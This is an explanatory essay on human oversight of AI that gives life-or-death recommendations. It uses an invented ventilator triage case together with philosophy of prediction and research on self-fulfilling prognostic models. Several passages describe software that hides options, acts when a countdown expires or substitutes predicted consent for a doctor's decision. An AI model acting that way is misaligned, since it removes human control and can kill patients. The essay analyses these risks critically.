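# Human Override and Life-or-Death Choices That an AI Presents as Inevitable

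## What is a machine claiming when it says a death is inevitable?

Human override is a person's decision to reject, stop or reverse what an automated system recommends or does. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) reports that people in many fields increasingly regard human oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard against the risks of AI. Oversight is especially difficult when the system's message is that someone will die, that only certain courses of action remain, and that time is short.

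An invented example, the ventilator case, has all of these features. Patient A is on the only ventilator available to a hospital ward, and the hospital's software estimates his or her chance of survival at 4%. Patient B has just arrived, and the software estimates her chance at 60% if she goes on the ventilator within 15 minutes. The doctor's screen shows two buttons, "withdraw from A" and "let B die", marks the first as recommended and starts a countdown. The screen doesn't show that a nurse could squeeze air into B's lungs by hand, that an ambulance could take one of the patients to another hospital, or that an operating theatre in the same building has a machine that ventilates patients. Perhaps none of these would work, but the doctor can't find out unless she thinks of them, and she may not while the countdown is running.

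### What "inevitable" can mean

In its strongest sense, "inevitable" means that the death will occur whatever anyone does. The screen doesn't support this claim for either patient. B's 60% is a prediction of what will happen if someone takes a stated action, and there would be no point in freeing a ventilator for her if she were going to die regardless. A's 4% comes closer to supporting the claim, but it still means that four in a hundred such patients survive, if the figure is right, and the screen doesn't state what treatment the figure assumes. If the developers computed it from the records of patients who stayed on a ventilator and received the hospital's usual care, it indicates how A will probably fare under that care. To show that A will die under any treatment, someone would need evidence that comparable patients received each available treatment and none survived, or a physiological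 reason why no treatment could make a difference.

A more natural reading of the screen is that one of the two patients has to die, without specifying which. This is a claim that no other options exist, so one workable alternative is enough to refute it. It concerns the option set, meaning the courses of action the system shows the person, which may be fewer than those that exist. Accuracy in predicting survival has almost no bearing on it. A model could have been right about every patient the hospital ever admitted while its database had no entry for the machine in the operating theatre. Evidence for the claim would be an inventory of which machines are in the building and who is using them, which staff could ventilate by hand and for how long, and which nearby hospitals have a bed, along with when somebody last checked.

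The omission can matter even if the missing course is worse for B than the ventilator. Take the expected number of survivors, which is presumably what the recommendation rests on, and assume that A dies once off the ventilator:

- Withdrawing from A and ventilating B gives 0.60.
- Leaving A in place and doing nothing for B gives 0.04, if B then dies.
- Leaving A in place and ventilating B by hand gives 0.04 + *h*, where *h* is B's chance of survival under hand ventilation.

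The last course is better whenever *h* is greater than 0.56. So if B's chances by hand are only slightly worse than her chances on the machine, the recommended button is the wrong one by the software's own measure. In practice *h* might be far lower, since hand ventilation occupies a nurse and may only keep B alive until a transfer. But the doctor cannot tell from the screen whether anyone estimated *h*.

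The second button's wording contains the same hidden claim. "Let B die" combines an act (leaving A on the ventilator) with a forecast of its result. "Keep A on the ventilator" would describe only the act, and whether B then dies depends on what else people do for her. The countdown contains a similar hidden claim about time. The 60% applies to ventilation within 15 minutes, and the screen shows no figure for minute 16, when B's chance might be 58% or zero.

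"Inevitable" can also be a claim about the doctor, that she will choose as predicted. The evidence for that is a record of past choices. If 95 of the last 100 doctors to see such a screen pressed the recommended button, the next one probably will too. But the record contains no information about A's lungs, and it is poor evidence that the 95 were right, because they were all choosing between the same two buttons.

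A designer could nonetheless build on predictions of this kind. *Human in the counterfactual loop*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, describes a system that uses predictions to detect conditions its users would have objected to if they had foreseen them. One of its examples is a program that buys assets, where a purchase might turn out to have ethical or legal repercussions. This has some appeal as a way of catching problems that nobody had time to look for. It would be different if the hospital's software didn't ask the doctor because it predicted that she would agree. The prediction would then replace her decision, and she would lose the few minutes in which she might have thought of the operating theatre.

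### From prediction to action

Several steps lie between the 4% figure and the moment someone disconnects patient A. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers engineers a framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate and how far. It has four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In the ventilator case, the software reads the monitors and the bed list, computes the two survival figures and recommends withdrawal. Disconnecting patient A is the fourth stage. Software that gives people predictions or recommendations and leaves the act to them is called a decision-support system.

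Prediction belongs to the analysis stage and recommendation to the stage after it. Getting from a prediction to a recommendation requires a rule about what to aim for, which no patient record contains. The rule "save as many people as possible" turns the two percentages into "withdraw from A", while "never take a treatment away from a patient who still has a chance" turns them into the opposite advice. A doctor can therefore accept both percentages and reject the recommendation without contradicting herself. Somebody also decides, at the recommendation stage, which actions the software will compare.

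Engineers have long ranked systems by how much of this sequence the machine takes over. The best-known ranking is a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978. In the version printed in the FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the design standard of the US Federal Aviation Administration, the lowest level is a system that offers no assistance. Going up, the system:

- offers a complete set of alternatives;
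- narrows them down to a few;
- suggests one;
- executes an action once the user approves;
- allows the user a limited time to veto before it executes.

Systems at the next levels up act and then inform the user, either always or only sometimes, and a system at the top level acts without any human intervention. *Ways of Applying Artificial Intelligence in Software Engineering* (2018) includes a variant of this scale with a level that closely fits the ventilator case. At that level, the computer offers a restricted set of alternatives and suggests one, but the human still makes and carries out the final decision.

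For tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, the FAA chapter advises designers to go no further than having the system suggest a preferred alternative. The hospital's screen stays within that limit if the doctor has to disconnect A herself. But the advice seems to overlook the options a screen leaves out. The scale ranks narrowing the options to a few as a lower level of automation than suggesting one, so a screen that omits the one course that might have saved both patients is still well within the limit.

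Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects more broadly that the scale forces designers to trade human control against automation when they could have a lot of both. The ventilator case supports this. Software that searched every ward and hospital in the region for a spare ventilator would be more automated than the software on the doctor's screen, and it would give her more control over what happens to A and B.

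### In, on and out of the loop

A second set of terms, long used in the debate on autonomous weapons, describes where the person stands in relation to the system. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons into those that select targets and deliver force only on a human command (human in the loop), those that do so under the oversight of an operator who can override them (human on the loop), and those that do so with no human input (human out of the loop). Outside the military, a system with a human in the loop likewise cannot act until a person approves, and one with a human on the loop acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it.

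Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that having a human "in" the loop differs in kind from having one "on" the loop, and that the ten-level scale wrongly treats the difference as one more step. A process that requires approval produces no result without the person's contribution, whereas one that allows a period for a veto runs to its end unless the person intervenes.

The countdown in the ventilator case could belong to either arrangement, and the doctor needs to know which. If nothing happens when the clock reaches zero, she was in the loop, her silence counted as a refusal, and the clock was only information about B's condition. If the software shuts off A's ventilator at zero, she was on the loop and her silence counted as consent. The screen looks the same in both cases, but if she freezes or a nurse calls her away to another bed, she leaves A on the ventilator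 under the first arrangement and kills him under the second.

Whether a person is in, on or outside the loop also depends on the process in question. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but picks its own route unless the driver overrides it. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the route. The doctor may likewise be in the loop for withdrawing A's ventilator, but she is outside the loop for drawing up the options, since the software produced the two buttons before she looked at the screen.

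Some systems have to run without anyone in or on the loop. Shneiderman lists airbags, anti-lock brakes, pacemakers and implantable defibrillators, where a person has no time to intervene, and he asks for extremely careful design, extensive testing and monitoring. A driver can't interrupt emergency braking, but as Baum and Laux point out, someone can adjust its sensitivity beforehand. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes people as "over the loop" when they set a system's objectives and review its results in aggregate, and it warns that they see harm to individuals late. An airbag has to act at once, but fifteen minutes is enough time to phone the operating theatre, so speed alone can't justify leaving the doctor out.

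### The powers a person can hold

"The doctor can override it" might refer to any of several powers, and a hospital can grant one while withholding the rest.

The power to approve means that nothing happens without her consent. This protects A from a machine acting alone, but the protection is easily weakened. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes approval of each decision as the strongest and slowest form of control, and one that degrades into rubber-stamping when there are many decisions. People also tend to follow automated cues despite available evidence against them, which is known as automation bias.

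If the doctor has a veto, she can block a withdrawal that would otherwise go ahead, but she has to notice in time that something is wrong. A veto also only rules out one course of action. If she blocks the withdrawal and nobody does anything else, the result for B is the same as if she had pressed "let B die".

The ventilator case depends on the power to change the options. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, show how this power differs from the others. They model a system as a computation that sometimes stops to put a question to a person, and they count the question as real only if different answers, excluding "stop", lead to different sets of possible results. In their example, if a route planner presents one route for the driver to accept or reject, there is no real question, and the driver is merely monitoring. If it presents several routes to choose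 from, there is one real question, at the very end. If the driver is involved from the start in deciding where and when to travel and how many stops to make, there are many. They think this last planner has the greatest potential for safety and human agency.

By this test, the doctor faces a real question when she chooses between the hospital's two buttons, since her answer determines whether A lives or dies. But neither button leads to hand ventilation. The test can't show that this is the wrong question, because it compares only the results the system can produce and ignores the ones its designers left out. The doctor needs a way to add a course of action and have the software estimate B's chances under it, or else the authority to leave the screen and arrange it herself.

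Finally, she may be able to switch the system off. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the human oversight provision of the EU's AI Act, lists this power separately from the others. The people overseeing a high-risk system must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and also to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. For a surgical robot or a factory arm, the safe state is fairly clear. In the ventilator case, stopping the software leaves A on the ventilator and B without one, which is safe only for A. The article doesn't name a power to change the options. A doctor who can disregard the output can look for a third course, but she has to find it without help from the software.

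Gaube and colleagues add that to intervene, people must understand when action is needed and have enough causal influence to carry it out. They warn that oversight creates an illusion of control when it gives people responsibility without the agency to prevent harm. A doctor with two buttons and a countdown, who will have to explain A's death to his family, is close to that position.

### Who decides?

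*On Meaningful Human Control in High-Stakes Machine-Human Partnerships*, by McCoy, Burkell and colleagues, gives two broad reasons for wanting a person in charge. People can improve how well the system performs, particularly on unusual cases, and someone has to be responsible. The main views on who should have the final say differ partly in how they weigh these two reasons.

One answer is that the person always decides. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) takes this position for choices that concern life and safety, holding that people must keep the ability to reject or alter the system's output. Another is that whichever party is more accurate should decide, because B is no better off dying of a human error than of a mechanical one. It's also possible that the decision already belongs to the people who settled on two buttons and 15 minutes, whichever button the doctor presses. Or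 an institution can divide control in advance, as in the aircraft described in the National Academies' *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems*, where automatic systems control the engines every millisecond and pilots control the plane from minute to minute.

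## Does an accurate prediction make an outcome inevitable?

Suppose the hospital's software has never been wrong about a patient like A, and it now predicts that he will die. The doctor might conclude that anything she does for him is wasted effort. Ancient philosophers called this reasoning the Idle Argument, because anyone who followed it consistently would never do anything.

### The Idle Argument

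There is a well-known version in Cicero's *De Fato*, which the Roman statesman wrote in 44 BC and H. Rackham translated into English in 1942. It concerns a sick person who is wondering whether to call a doctor:

1. If you are fated to recover, you will recover whether you call a doctor or not.
2. If you are fated not to recover, you won't recover whether you call a doctor or not.
3. You are fated either to recover or not to recover.
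4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Cicero points out that the argument doesn't need the word "fate". You could replace "you are fated to recover" with "it has always been true that you will recover" and reach the same conclusion. The argument therefore matters for software that makes forecasts, because an accurate forecast is also a true statement about the future.

Chrysippus, who became head of the Stoic school in Athens in 230 BC, believed in fate but still rejected the argument. None of his treatises survives, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chrysippus (c. 280—207 B.C.E.)*, so we know his reply from Cicero, who disagreed with him on many points. Chrysippus distinguished simple facts from complex ones. It is a simple fact, in his example, that Socrates will die on a certain day whatever he does. "Laius will have a son, Oedipus" is complex, because it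 can't come true whether or not Laius sleeps with a woman. If Milo is going to wrestle at Olympia, it likewise makes no sense to say he will do so with or without an opponent. Recovery can also be complex. If you are going to recover because a doctor treats you, then calling the doctor is as much a part of your fate as recovering, and step 1 is false.

The mistake in step 1 doesn't depend on believing in fate. "You would recover even without a doctor" doesn't follow from "You will recover," because a prediction of what will happen doesn't establish what would happen in a different situation. For example, a passenger who will land in Rome tonight would not be landing there if she had stayed at home.

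The prediction "A will die" has the same ambiguity. It states a simple fact, in Chrysippus's sense, if the disease will kill him under any treatment, and a complex one if he will die because somebody disconnects him. The doctor can't tell which kind of fact it is from the software's perfect record of predicting deaths, since the software would have been right in both cases.

Chrysippus's reply gives the phone call a role in the recovery, but if the call is fated as well, it's hard to see how making it is up to the patient. Carneades, the leading critic of the Stoics, preferred a different argument. If everything has prior causes, he said, then everything belongs to one connected web and happens by necessity, and nothing is in our power. But something is in our power, so not everything happens by fate. Cicero thinks this is much stronger than the Idle Argument, but he insists that it works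 only for causes. He says it would be nonsense to argue the same way from the mere fact that statements about the future are already true.

Modern philosophers call the two ideas determinism and fatalism. Determinism is the view that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* defines fatalism as the view that events are destined to occur no matter what we do. Unlike a fatalist about A's survival, a determinist can consistently believe that A's survival depends on what the doctor does in the next 15 minutes.

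### The modal error

It's tempting to say that if a prediction is true, then what it predicts has to happen. This could mean either of two things. Let *T* stand for "the software truly predicted that A would die" and *D* for "A dies", and read □ as "necessarily":

- □(*T* → *D*): necessarily, if the software truly predicted A's death, A dies.
- *T* → □*D*: if the software truly predicted A's death, A dies necessarily.

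The statement □(*T* → *D*) is trivially true, because a prediction of death is true only if the death follows. It doesn't support *T* → □*D*, the much stronger claim that if the prediction was true, nothing could have saved A. It is necessarily true that if a man is a bachelor, he is unmarried, but plenty of bachelors could marry tomorrow. They would then stop being bachelors, just as the prediction would have been false if A had lived.

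Cicero also gives a better argument for the same conclusion. Diodorus, a logician whom Chrysippus worked hard to oppose, held that only what is or will be true is possible. Cicero illustrates the dispute with an astrologer's rule that nobody born at the rising of the Dog Star will die at sea. Fabius was born then, and since nobody can change the past, his birth is in that sense necessary. Whatever follows from something necessary is also necessary, so Fabius can't die at sea.

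This argument puts the □ in the right place, since □*D* does follow from □(*T* → *D*) and □*T* together. The question is whether a prediction's truth is past and settled in the way that a birth is. If the software printed its forecast on Monday, nobody can undo the printing on Tuesday, but whether the forecast was true still depends on what happens to A on Tuesday. In the fourteenth century, William of Ockham relied on this sort of distinction to argue that God's foreknowledge leaves people free. Cicero himself thought that people who say a future truth can't turn into a falsehood are only explaining what the words mean.

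He adds that if a natural cause prevented Fabius from dying at sea, then Fabius really couldn't die at sea. Inevitability seems to depend on such causes in A's case too. If A's death is inevitable, the state of his lungs and the lack of any effective treatment make it so, and it would be just as inevitable if the hospital had never bought the software.

The case would be different if the software couldn't be wrong about A, rather than merely being right about it. A track record can't establish that the software couldn't be wrong, because it covers only the care that past patients received.

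### Overall and conditional predictions

The 4% figure in the ventilator case can be entirely accurate and still mislead the doctor. Suppose the developers computed it from 100 past patients like A:

| What the doctors did | Patients | Survivors | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrew support | 90 | 0 | 0% |
| Kept the patient on support | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| All patients | 100 | 4 | 4% |

The 4% is an overall prediction. It estimates what will happen to a patient like A, given whatever doctors usually do. The 40% is a conditional prediction, an estimate of what will happen if the doctor takes a stated action. The two are related by simple arithmetic:

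0.04 = (0.9 × 0) + (0.1 × 0.4)

The weights 0.9 and 0.1 reflect the doctors' decisions rather than the patients' disease. If doctors at another hospital kept half of such patients on support, and the survival rates in the two groups stayed the same, overall survival there would be 20%. Software could accurately predict 4% at one hospital and 20% at the other for patients with the same disease. So 4% is an odd number to show someone who is deciding whether to withdraw support, because it combines the outcomes of both choices. If she withdraws support because of it, she adds another death to the records it is based on, which makes the prediction partly self-fulfilling.

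The choice of figure changes how the doctor's options compare. With 4% for A, ventilating B by hand is better than pressing the recommended button only if B's chance by hand is above 56%. With 40% for A, that threshold drops to 20%.

But the doctor shouldn't simply replace 4% with 40%. Doctors don't choose at random whom to keep on support, and they may well have kept the ten healthiest. In that case, some of the difference between 0% and 40% comes from who the patients were rather than from the ventilator. The records alone don't show how much. Keeping all 100 on support would have saved 4 patients if none of the other 90 could have survived, and 94 if all of them could have. The table fits any number in between equally well.

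Ten patients is also a very small sample. Even if doctors had picked them at random, 4 survivors out of 10 would give a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 74% for the true survival rate.

To do better, the hospital would need cases in which something unrelated to the patient's health decided who stayed on support. A randomised trial would provide them, though few families would agree to one. It might be enough to compare two consultants who are assigned patients by rota, one of whom habitually withdraws support early and the other late. If the late consultant's patients survive more often, longer ventilation is a likely reason. Without such evidence, the honest message on the screen would be that A's chance of surviving on continued support is unknown, and that 4% may be much too low.

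### When the person hears the prediction

The predictions so far have been about A, but they can also be about the doctor. For example, the screen might display "you will withdraw" because 95 of the last 100 doctors did.

A prediction like this can fail because she reads it. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, give a simple example. A predictor has to write down 0 or 1 as its forecast of what a second system will output a little later. The second system reads the forecast and is built to output the other digit, so whichever digit the predictor writes will be wrong.

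More information or a faster computer wouldn't help. Suppose everybody knows that the predictor writes 0 when it can't find a solution. Then everybody, including the predictor, can work out that the device will output 1, but the predictor still can't write 1 without making that prediction false. A later paper, *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens, 2022), adds that a predictor may have the correct answer stored in its memory but be unable to reveal it.

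A system can defy a prediction without free will or even a mind. Michael Scriven discussed a similar case in 1965 and concluded that human behaviour is essentially unpredictable, but Rummens and Cuypers point out that a trivial computer program can do the opposite of whatever prediction it receives. This doesn't require a gap in the laws of nature either. An observer outside the universe who knew its initial state and laws could calculate both the forecast and the output, and would see that the forecast was going to be wrong. A predictor inside the universe is worse off because its forecast is a physical event that affects the output. The laws already fix what the predictor will write and what the device will do, but nothing guarantees that the two will match.

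Rummens and Cuypers also describe the reverse device, which always does what the forecast says, so any forecast it receives comes true. A doctor who always follows the software's prediction is like this device. "You will withdraw" would be accurate for her, but "you will keep A on the ventilator" would have been accurate too. The software's success in predicting her is therefore no evidence of which choice is better.

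Real people presumably fall somewhere in between, rejecting a prediction under some conditions and going along with it under others. Rummens and Cuypers suggest, for example, that people might reject a prediction if they find out that the predictor means to manipulate them. They call this ability to accept or reject a prediction "take-it-or-leave-it control", and using it takes time. They consider a predictor that succeeds by waiting until the other system can no longer react, and they object that this makes the idea of a prediction rather meaningless. Similarly, a hospital screen that displayed "you will withdraw" only in the last half-second of the countdown would be right more often because people would have too little time to react.

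In *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?*, the British brain scientist Donald MacKay imagines an observer who knows everything about your brain and wants to tell you whether you will have porridge or prunes for breakfast. Reading the prediction changes your brain, so it is no longer in the state the observer used to make the prediction. If the observer tries to allow for that change, the new prediction changes your brain again, and so on without end. MacKay says the prediction becomes, for you, "an invitation to choose". A sneeze is different because, past a certain point, you can't stop it even if someone tells you it's coming. The observer can still predict your breakfast accurately, as long as you never hear the prediction.

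In *Man as a Mechanism*, MacKay (1960) also claims that such a description of your brain isn't "the truth", because anyone would be right to believe the truth, whereas your believing this description would make it out of date. He calls your choice "logically indeterminate" for you.

MacKay's argument goes too far. Rummens and Cuypers object that his notion of truth requires facts about what you will do to be independent of earlier events that help cause it, such as your reading the prediction. The regress also sometimes ends. MacKay accepts that an observer could account for how a prediction would affect your breathing and make one that stays correct when you read it. The same should be possible for many voluntary acts. For example, if the screen displayed "you will not set fire to the ward", the prediction would still be correct after the doctor read it.

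A forecast can be accurate even when it is announced to people who dislike being predicted. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that if people's reactions vary smoothly with the forecast and stay within bounds, some forecast remains correct after publication. Suppose that 90% of doctors withdraw when they see no forecast, and that each percentage point announced lowers this by half a point. If the hospital announces 90%, only 45% withdraw. But if it announces 60%, then 60% withdraw (90 − 30), and the forecast is right. This works for a percentage of doctors, but not for a yes-or-no forecast about one doctor who is set on doing the opposite.

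People can make a prediction false without wanting to defy it. *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) discusses a standard example in which an economist forecasts a glut of wheat and a fall in its price. Farmers, who only want to make money, believe the forecast and plant other crops, so there is no glut and the price may even rise. Similarly, a doctor who believes that B will die without a ventilator may phone the operating theatre and so prevent the predicted death, which is the purpose of such a warning.

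A forecast of A's death is safe from this only to the extent that nobody can prevent the death. Rummens and Cuypers give the example of Jupiter, whose orbit we can predict because our calculations have no noticeable effect on it. The forecast of A's death is like that prediction if his disease is untreatable, but more like the one about wheat if a different treatment would help.

### What this leaves to determinism

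The device that does the opposite of what is predicted is itself deterministic, so it isn't evidence against determinism. It shows that determinism doesn't guarantee that someone inside the universe can predict successfully. Deery and Nahmias's *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails* likewise denies that determinism implies that perfect prediction is possible in a world with laws like ours, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* states that determinism is not a thesis about predictability.

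It is more doubtful that any of this helps to show that we have free will. Rummens and Cuypers conjecture that take-it-or-leave-it control is part of free agency, and that people could have it in a deterministic world. They concede that unpredictability is neither necessary nor sufficient for freedom. If someone correctly predicts that you will help your neighbour mend a shed, and you have no reason not to, you still help freely. Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, rejects using cases of defied predictions to argue that free will is compatible with determinism. This doubt seems reasonable, because if a doctor's past and the laws of nature ensure that she defies the screen, someone who thinks determinism rules out freedom will say that she is no freer than if they had ensured that she obeyed.

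### Deciding under a prediction

The doctor still has to decide what to do about A. Can she deliberate about it if she believes the words "you will withdraw"?

Immanuel Kant held that a rational being can act only if it thinks of itself as free. It has to see its judgements as resting on its own reasons, and it can't knowingly let something else settle them. On this view, the doctor can't use the prediction as a reason to withdraw, just as she can't do a sum by predicting what she will write down. This seems to describe deciding accurately, but it doesn't show that her choice is free of prior causes. Kant thought it was enough, for practical purposes, that rational beings have to think of themselves as free.

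Peter van Inwagen, who thinks that free will and determinism are incompatible, says that anyone who deliberates between two acts shows that she believes she can do either. Suppose you are in a room with two doors and know that one is unlocked and the other is locked and impassable, but not which is which. You could deliberate about which handle to try, but it's much harder to imagine deliberating about which door to leave by. If the doctor takes "you will withdraw" to mean "you are unable to do anything else", then on van Inwagen's view she can't go on deliberating without contradicting herself. But that reading repeats the modal error, since 95 of 100 doctors pressing one button is no evidence that any of them was unable to press the other.

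Derk Pereboom thinks a person can deliberate rationally while believing that determinism is true and that only one of the acts she is considering is really possible. She has to be uncertain which of them she will do. She also has to believe that her deliberation is effective, meaning that for each act, if she judged it best, she would normally do it as a result. This explains the two doors at least as well, because deciding on the left-hand door won't get you out of the room if it's locked.

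Pereboom's account gives the doctor a reason to check whether the buttons work. A 95% forecast leaves her uncertain, so she can deliberate as long as they do. If the software will disconnect A when the countdown ends, whatever she presses, then deliberating over the buttons is pointless and she should be at the bedside. Because the account also requires uncertainty, she could no longer rationally deliberate about withdrawing if the screen made her certain that she would, even if both buttons worked.

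David Velleman's theory offers a solution to this problem. He regards an intention as a kind of belief about what one will do, which tends to make itself true. The evidence may favour "I will withdraw", but if the doctor concluded "I will keep A on the ventilator", she would do so and be right. So she may disregard the record of the 95 doctors when she decides, although a nurse betting on her choice should not. Velleman thinks that when our future feels open, we are noticing this freedom to believe either thing, which is compatible with determinism.

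The licence covers only what her intention can bring about, so it doesn't entitle her to believe that A will live. It also weakens if the prediction is based on her own history. Suppose she resolved to refuse on each of the last five occasions, but gave in every time with ten seconds left. Then "you will withdraw" is useful information about how she behaves under a countdown, and a sensible response would be to ask a colleague to stand beside her.

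Richard Holton, writing about how people slide from determinism to resignation, separates determinism from predictability, the claim that someone can know what will happen. He thinks determinism is plausible but that there is a strong argument against predictability. He agrees that "what will be will be" is no reason to stop trying to influence the future, but he finds the argument for resignation more plausible when it starts from predictability. If a doctor really knew that a patient was going to die, it would be strange for her to keep trying to save him.

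That answer doesn't rule out knowing that a particular patient will die. Doctors sometimes do know that no treatment will save a patient, and then it makes sense to give up on a cure and treat the pain. But whether "You will withdraw" is correct depends partly on what the doctor does after reading it. The philosopher Carissa Véliz thinks predictions about people can function as orders. If the doctor resigns herself to this one, she treats it as an order and presses the button, and the software's record improves from 95 correct predictions for 100 doctors to 96 for 101.

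## Can acting on a prediction of death cause the death?

If the doctor in the ventilator case believes that A will die, she may disconnect him, and then he will die. The forecast will be correct, but it will also be one of the causes of his death. A prediction that helps to bring about what it predicts is called a self-fulfilling prophecy. The sociologist Robert K. Merton coined the term in 1948 for false beliefs that become true because people act on them. His definition doesn't clearly cover this case, because the belief that A will die may have been true all along.

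### How a prediction fulfils itself

King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, give a broader account, on which a prediction fulfils itself if four things happen:

1. Somebody treats it as credible.
2. Somebody employs it, by acting on it or otherwise relying on it.
3. The system that the prediction concerns is sensitive to this use of it.
4. The predicted outcome occurs as a result.

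People often find a prediction credible for reasons that have little to do with the evidence for it. King and Mertens mention the predictor's reputation, other people's reliance on the prediction, and the lack of any other prediction. The last surely matters to a doctor who has 15 minutes. Disconnecting A is the obvious way to use the prediction, but merely expecting his death also counts as using it, and a nurse who expects it might check on him less often. A's survival depends on what the doctor and nurse do, whereas carrying umbrellas has no effect on whether it rains tomorrow.

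The fourth condition rules out coincidences. If the doctor decides to disconnect A but A's heart stops before she reaches the bed, the prediction comes true but isn't self-fulfilling.

Acting on a prediction that A will die can cause A's death even if A would have died anyway. In *Why all self-fulfilling prophecies matter*, Mayli Mertens compares this to a boxer who dies from an accidental blow, which still caused his death even though he would have collapsed from heart failure soon afterwards. King and Mertens call a prophecy "transformative" if the outcome would not have occurred without it, and "operative" if it brings about an outcome that would have occurred anyway. Once A is dead, it may be impossible to tell which kind the prediction was.

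A prediction can also come true by changing how people measure the outcome. A teacher who hears that a pupil will do well might set him harder exercises, so that he learns more, but she might instead just mark his essay more generously. Similarly, extra patrols in a predicted crime hotspot can record more crime even if nobody there behaves any differently. Expectations have little effect on whether a patient is recorded as dead. But doctors often predict a "poor outcome", which can include a lasting disorder of consciousness, and somebody then has to judge whether the patient has one. A doctor who expects no recovery might mistake a deliberate movement for a reflex.

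Responsibility for the outcome is hard to assign, because the developers can say they only made a forecast and the doctor can say she only acted on it. King and Mertens trace this to a "process mistake", which is treating something as independent of your own activity when you are influencing it. They accept that doctors who withdraw life support from a coma patient needn't be making this mistake, since everyone involved may understand that the prognosis will lead to the death. Even then, nobody finds out whether the prognosis was right, because the patient dies after support is withdrawn.

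### Errors that leave no trace

People normally discover that a prediction is wrong when events don't match it. King and Mertens imagine two police captains who receive daily forecasts of crime hotspots from software that a faulty update has made essentially random. One captain sends extra officers to the predicted hotspots, where they record extra crime, so she trusts the forecasts more. The other uses the forecasts only to share out the hard shifts and doesn't patrol any area more heavily. After a month, she notices that the crime figures don't match the forecasts and starts looking for the fault.

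When doctors withdraw treatment because software predicts death, the resulting deaths can hide the software's mistakes. Suppose that software flags 100 patients as certain to die, but 10 of them would have lived with treatment. Doctors withdraw treatment from all 100, and all 100 die. The hospital records an accuracy of 100% because every flagged patient died, but the doctors acted on the claim that death was certain, which was true of only 90.

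The hospital would have the same record however many of the patients could have lived:

| Flagged patients who would live with treatment | Recorded accuracy if doctors withdraw treatment from all 100 | Recorded accuracy if doctors treat all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 100% | 90% |
| 50 | 100% | 50% |

If nobody can survive without the treatment and doctors withdraw it from all 100 patients, the probability of 100 deaths is 1 in every row, so the deaths aren't evidence for one row over another. Software that picked the patients by lottery would have the same perfect record.

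Mertens, King and colleagues (2021), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, point out that this makes the 90 correct predictions uninformative too, because nobody can tell them apart from the 10 mistakes. If doctors continued treatment for 20 of the 100 patients, chosen at random, the chance that at least one of them survived would be about 90%. One survivor would be enough to disprove the claim that all 100 were certain to die.

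The error can also spread if the developers retrain the software on the hospital's records, because the 100 deaths will train the new version to predict that patients like these never survive. Mertens and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which a new test can repeat the mistakes of an old one. Researchers check the new test against what happened to each patient, but some of those patients died because doctors withdrew support based on the old test. One established test, which measures the brain's electrical response to nerve stimulation, has an estimated false positive rate of 7.7%. A false positive here is a prediction of a poor outcome for someone who would have recovered.

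Doctors also learn about only one kind of mistake. They see the severe brain damage and the distressed family when they have been too optimistic, but if they are too pessimistic and withdraw support from a patient who would have recovered, they never find out. Mertens and colleagues worry that this pushes doctors and researchers further towards predicting poor outcomes.

### When a good score is a bad sign

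Hospitals commonly judge a predictive model by its discrimination and, less often, by its calibration. Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients, and it is usually measured by the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor has a higher predicted chance of survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Calibration is how closely the predicted chances match actual survival rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 30% of the patients it gives a 30% chance of survival will survive. A model that halved every patient's true chance of survival would still rank patients in the correct order, but it would be badly calibrated.

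Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove that a model can harm patients while its discrimination stays the same or improves. They consider a hospital that used to follow a fixed policy π₀, treating everyone or no one. It now adopts a policy π_f, under which doctors treat only patients whose prediction is above some threshold. If the prediction is of survival, then:

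- the model is self-fulfilling if AUC(π_f) ≥ AUC(π₀);
- it is harmful to a group of patients if fewer of them survive under π_f than under π₀.

This statistical sense of "self-fulfilling" concerns the model's score after deployment rather than the cause of any one death. A model that meets both conditions is a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy.

One example is radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. To spare some patients the side effects, a hospital gives the treatment only to those whom a model expects to live at least six months. These patients have slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds the treatment from the patients who would benefit most.

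Suppose there are 100 patients in the slow-growing group and 100 in the fast-growing group. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 60 of the slow-growing group and 40 of the fast-growing group survive for six months, and the model's AUC is 0.60. The hospital then stops treating the fast-growing group, and only 10 of them survive. Thirty more people die, and the AUC rises to 0.77 because the hospital's decision has widened the difference in survival between the two groups.

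Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that this is bound to happen when doctors who previously treated everyone start treating only the group with the better prediction, provided three other conditions hold. The mix of patients must stay the same, some patients in each group must survive both before and after the change, and the treatment must improve survival in the group that loses it without reducing survival in the other group. The result doesn't depend on the model's initial discrimination. In their simulations, the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1, and the harm didn't require unusually large treatment effects.

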